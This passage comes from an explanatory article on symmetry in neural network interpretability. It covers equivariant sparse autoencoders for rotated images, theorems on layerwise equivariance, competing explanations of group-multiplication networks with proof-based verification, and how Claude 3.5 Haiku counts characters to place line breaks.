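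- A matrix M learns to convert the activations for an image into those for the same image after a 90-degree turn. Applying M twice gives the activations after 180 degrees, and so on.

A second matrix handles flips. A larger group of rotations would still need only one matrix, while each entry in a group crosscoder gets longer with every added transformation.

The map M can mix neurons freely, so the method doesn't require the network to contain rotated copies. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) had already described a way to learn such a map from data, to capture how a network's representation changes when the image does.

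Erdogan and Lucic measured R², the fraction of the variance in the transformed activations that a single matrix, M, could predict. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions. They compared it with a baseline that assumes the activations don't change. The last column below is calculated from their figures for 90-degree rotations.

| Network | R², no change | R², learned matrix | Share of the baseline's error removed |
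|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The matrix explains almost all of the change that rotation causes in the small convolutional network's activations. The vision transformer's R² of 0.981 is nearly as high, but mostly because its activations change so little. For galaxies and blood cells, a single matrix leaves about half or more of the change unexplained.

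To test whether the SAEs could find the right features, Erdogan and Lucic used a toy model, generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. The activations had 16 dimensions and contained between 8 and 32 features, each with four orientations. As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary ones but were better at recovering the features and detecting when they were present.

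Erdogan and Lucic think the ordinary SAEs learned entries that help reconstruct many different inputs but don't match any true feature. This seems plausible, but the toy data follow exactly the rule built into the equivariant SAEs, so the test favours them.

The true features of a real network aren't known, so Erdogan and Lucic evaluated the SAEs with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the answer to a question about an image from the SAE's output. For images of four shapes, they used 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given shape was present or had a particular orientation. The equivariant SAEs gave the best results in nearly every comparison.

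In one set of tests, probes detecting a shape at a given orientation scored 0.81 out of 1 with an ordinary SAE and 0.89 with an equivariant one. When the images could also be flipped, the scores were 0.55 and 0.84. One exception was questions about a shape's position in images that could be flipped, where an ordinary SAE with four times as many entries scored 0.64 and the best equivariant one scored 0.60.

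Part of the advantage on questions about orientation may come from the set-up. The probes for these questions used reconstructions that the learned matrices had converted from the standard orientation to the image's actual one. The invariant features don't contain the actual orientation, so the researchers had to supply it. They gave the ordinary SAEs no equivalent information.

The tests on galaxies and blood cells avoid this problem because their probes used only the invariant features. The equivariant SAEs still did best at identifying four types of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell.

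Their reconstructions were usually worse than those of ordinary SAEs on the vision transformers and the galaxy network, but tended to be better on the two small networks trained on shapes. Researchers often judge SAEs by reconstruction quality, but Erdogan and Lucic argue that this can be misleading when the data have symmetries.

Probes trained directly on the network's activations often do better than probes trained on any of the SAEs. On galaxy images, probes on the equivariant SAEs matched probes on the raw activations once they could use enough features. The results therefore support choosing an equivariant SAE over an ordinary one, but they don't support always using an SAE for classification.

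Someone interpreting a network could have fewer features to label, because one entry could replace four, or eight if flips are included. Erdogan and Lucic didn't ask people to label the entries, so it remains untested whether each one is as easy to understand as a feature with a fixed orientation.

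## Beyond images: theorems, networks trained on group operations, and language models

Researchers found the feature families in image networks by looking for them, which doesn't explain why training produces them. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives part of an explanation. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable, every layer is equivariant too.

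Parameters are identifiable if the only other parameters that compute the same function are rearrangements of the same network. A rearrangement transforms the output of one layer and undoes the transformation at the input of the next. For example, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Networks with idle or duplicate neurons aren't identifiable, but the theorem also covers those that become identifiable once we ignore such neurons. We sometimes have to set leftover weights to zero first, so the result holds for some parameters that compute the function, but not for all of them.

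Mirror images show how the proof works. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image.

1. Mirror every filter in the first layer and leave the later weights alone. The new network treats each image as the old one treated its mirror image, so the two networks give the same answers.
2. Because the old parameters are identifiable, the new network must be a rearrangement of the old one. If the only possible rearrangements are permutations of neurons, every mirrored filter must already exist somewhere in the old first layer.
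3. The later weights haven't changed, so permuting the neurons must leave them as they were. This gives the rule W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Neurons form a family of copies only if the rearrangements are permutations. Whether they are depends on the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. A large class of S-shaped functions allows only permutations. Tanh also allows sign flips, so a neuron's partner may be its negative. A purely linear network allows any invertible matrix, so its layers can be equivariant without containing copies. Even a permutation may leave a neuron in place, and that neuron is then its own mirror image and has no partner.

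Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated this with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. Halfway through training, they added a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry. With tanh, the first layer contained symmetric filters and filters with mirrored copies, some of which were also negated. With GELU, a smooth function similar to the one in InceptionV1, many filters in a network trained to reproduce its input had negated copies that weren't mirrored. Such pairs let a signal pass through the layer unchanged, so the network can be equivariant without permuting its neurons.

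The theorem fits real image classifiers only loosely. It requires exact equivariance, which they don't have, and nobody has proved that deep networks with InceptionV1's activation function, ReLU, are identifiable. It also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry activations past a layer and are common in modern networks. The theorem explains mirrored pairs better than it explains the large rotation families, because training on upright photographs does little to make a classifier's output stay the same when an image is rotated.

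### Two explanations of the same network

Networks trained to combine the elements of a group are easier to study because their symmetry is exact and known in advance. The network takes two elements and scores every element of the group as their possible product. The main example in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses the group S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network has one hidden layer, and its possible inputs are the 14,400 ordered pairs of elements.

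Chughtai and colleagues explained it using representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest for the identity, so c = ab gets the highest score. The traces for two irreducible representations, which are ones that don't split into smaller representations, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the network's loss on test examples by 70 per cent.

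In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that a neuron's input weights were nearly constant on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, the rearrangements that send position 1 to position 3 form one block. In 126 of 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons without this pattern had no effect on accuracy. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple circuit that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They concluded that the network narrows down the product by ruling out blocks that can't contain it.

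In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found structure that both teams had missed. Each circuit uses a ρ-set, their name for a set of points that the matrices of one representation permute. The group S₃, the six rearrangements of three positions, is small enough to show how this works.

### A worked example: S₃

Suppose y swaps the contents of positions 1 and 2, and x then swaps the contents of positions 2 and 3. Together they send 1→3, 2→1 and 3→2. The network has to pick this result from the six possible rearrangements of three items.

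In the coset account, different neurons test for different moves, such as 1→3. Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. The neuron for i→j takes the value of the position that x sends to j and subtracts the value of the position to which y sends i. Here y sends 1 to 2 and x sends 2 to 3, so the neuron for 1→3 computes 0 − 0 = 0 and doesn't fire. Because x sends 1 to itself, the neuron for 1→1 computes 2 − 0 = 2, so it fires and lowers the scores of candidates that send 1 to 1. A neuron also doesn't fire when the difference is negative, so an inactive neuron doesn't prove that the product makes the move it tests for, and other neurons have to supply the missing information.

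The ρ-set account specifies the weights. Each rearrangement is a symmetry of an equilateral triangle, and the triangle's corners are the ρ-set. The values 2, 0 and −2 are, up to scale, the corners' positions when projected onto a line, and all nine neurons use the same line. The output weights are also geometric. A firing neuron for i→j subtracts its full activation from candidates that send i to j and adds half of it to the others.

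For this x and y, only three of the nine neurons fire:

| Candidate: where 1, 2, 3 go | 1→1 (activation 2) | 3→1 (activation 4) | 3→3 (activation 2) | Total score | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | +1 | +2 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | +1 | +2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −2 | +2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

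The last column gives the scores that the matrix account predicts. They correlate with the totals at 0.89, although no neuron multiplies matrices. This helps explain how Chughtai and colleagues could find strong evidence for an algorithm that the network may not use.

Any other pair of inputs produces the same six totals, assigned to different candidates. In general, the score f(z | x, y) of candidate z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so

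f(gz | gx, y) = f(z | x, y) and f(zh | x, yh) = f(z | x, y).

The network is therefore equivariant in each input separately, so for this idealised circuit, checking one of the 36 input pairs is enough to check them all. Trained networks follow the pattern only approximately.

Wu and colleagues conclude that both earlier teams were right about individual neurons but didn't show how the neurons work together. They prove that a neuron's weights come from a ρ-set exactly when the weights have both properties the teams found. Their account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, even though the two seem equally complex. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of points, while the other's has 10 points and needs 100.

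Later theory supports part of this account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar two-layer network that squares its sums instead of using ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group, an idealised form of training almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation (or a conjugate pair), in a simple form consistent with the ρ-set weights. They did not prove that the neurons form complete ρ-sets.

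The dispute shows that symmetry alone isn't enough to explain how a network computes. Both teams knew the exact group, could test every input and studied the same tiny architecture, yet they reached incompatible explanations. Symmetry can show that two neurons play corresponding roles without showing what those roles are. Experiments that altered the network didn't resolve the disagreement either. Stander and colleagues had found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as the coset account predicts. But Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account can't explain, and got similar results.

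### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Wu and colleagues therefore tested explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. The verifier can't take the explanation on trust: even if the explanation is wrong, the result must never exceed the true accuracy. It works as follows:

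1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads the runner-up in the idealised network. In the S₃ example the lead is 3.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

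Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. For m neurons and a group of |G| elements, this takes on the order of m|G|³ steps. The ρ-set verifier takes about m|G|² steps, partly because one run gives the idealised network's lead for every input.

A verifier's run can be written out as a formal proof whose length is proportional to the running time. To produce a shorter proof than brute force, the verifier has to replace many separate calculations with a few general ones. It can only do this without losing accuracy if the network has the structure that the explanation describes. A neat but inaccurate explanation gives a weak bound, so a short proof of a tight bound shows that the explanation compresses the network.

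The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average for S₅, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. An earlier version of the paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), gave the figure as 30 per cent. The saving should be greater for larger groups, because the verifier's number of steps grows more slowly than that of brute force.

For 45 of the 100 networks tested, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, with values close to 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted their account. The average guarantee for these was 91.7 per cent. In the others, some neurons used different projection lines or some pairs of points had no neuron.

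The verifier based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Although a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, this failure is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems, because someone might find a better way to turn that account into a proof.

Proof length also measures a computer's work, not a researcher's. Wu and colleagues needed two earlier studies and a lot of their own analysis to find an explanation that saves about a second and a half of computing time per network. The method is more useful for finding gaps in understanding, because they learned from failed proofs that they didn't understand nearly half of the networks.

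### Counting characters in a language model

Most language tasks have no known group. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies one with a simpler structure: how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives chunks of text called tokens, not a page layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually put line breaks in the right places.

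Gurnee and colleagues used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to produce a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which track the number of characters so far. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these ten features to the curve detectors in vision models, because each covers part of a continuous range.

The same information can also be described as a position on a curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Moving the activations along this curve changed where the model broke the line. Each of the ten features marks a place on the curve, and the strengths of neighbouring features give the positions in between. More generally, a family of features may be samples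 from a curve or curved surface, called a manifold.

The curve makes the next step much simpler to describe. Some attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, compare the current count with the line width. One of them transforms the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds when the line is nearly full. The same small offset works for a wide range of widths, much as one template describes all pairs of curve detectors at the same relative angle. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left. Describing the same mechanism in terms of separate features takes a long list of interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

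Shifting these counts is not strictly a group action, because some shifts leave the range, such as adding ten characters to 145. The features also aren't exact copies of one another, because those for higher counts cover wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues show that an idealised version, with counts arranged in a closed circle, has an exact shift symmetry. The model's curve resembles this version but has two ends, so its symmetry is only approximate.

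### Symmetry in words, and families that SAEs break up

Months form a closed cycle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that simple word models trained on such statistics should arrange months in a circle and years along an open curve, and they observed similar shapes in large language models. If this symmetry were exact, the 144 relationships between pairs of months would reduce to seven, one for each interval from zero to six months.

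*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of a language model's last layer. If the correct predictions for the days of the week have an exact cyclic symmetry, the best possible scores have the same symmetry, so a seven-by-seven table of scores contains only seven different numbers. The output weights of real models such as Mistral-7B show similar patterns. But a circle of days or months can be a blended representation, with no set of matching neurons.

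Finding such structures through SAE features may be harder than the line-breaking study suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in much the same way. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs often spread a curve over many overlapping, redundant features. Someone who labels these features one by one may miss the curve, or give a feature a meaning it only seems to have in isolation.

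Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that groups the features automatically by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. It recovered known structures and found new ones without needing a known transformation, such as rotating an image. Similar feature directions alone weren't always enough to identify a family. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this kind of grouping unreliable, because some features respond to a mixture of things. The alternative is to work out the curve by hand, which Gurnee and colleagues found took a lot of researchers' time even for something as simple as a character count.
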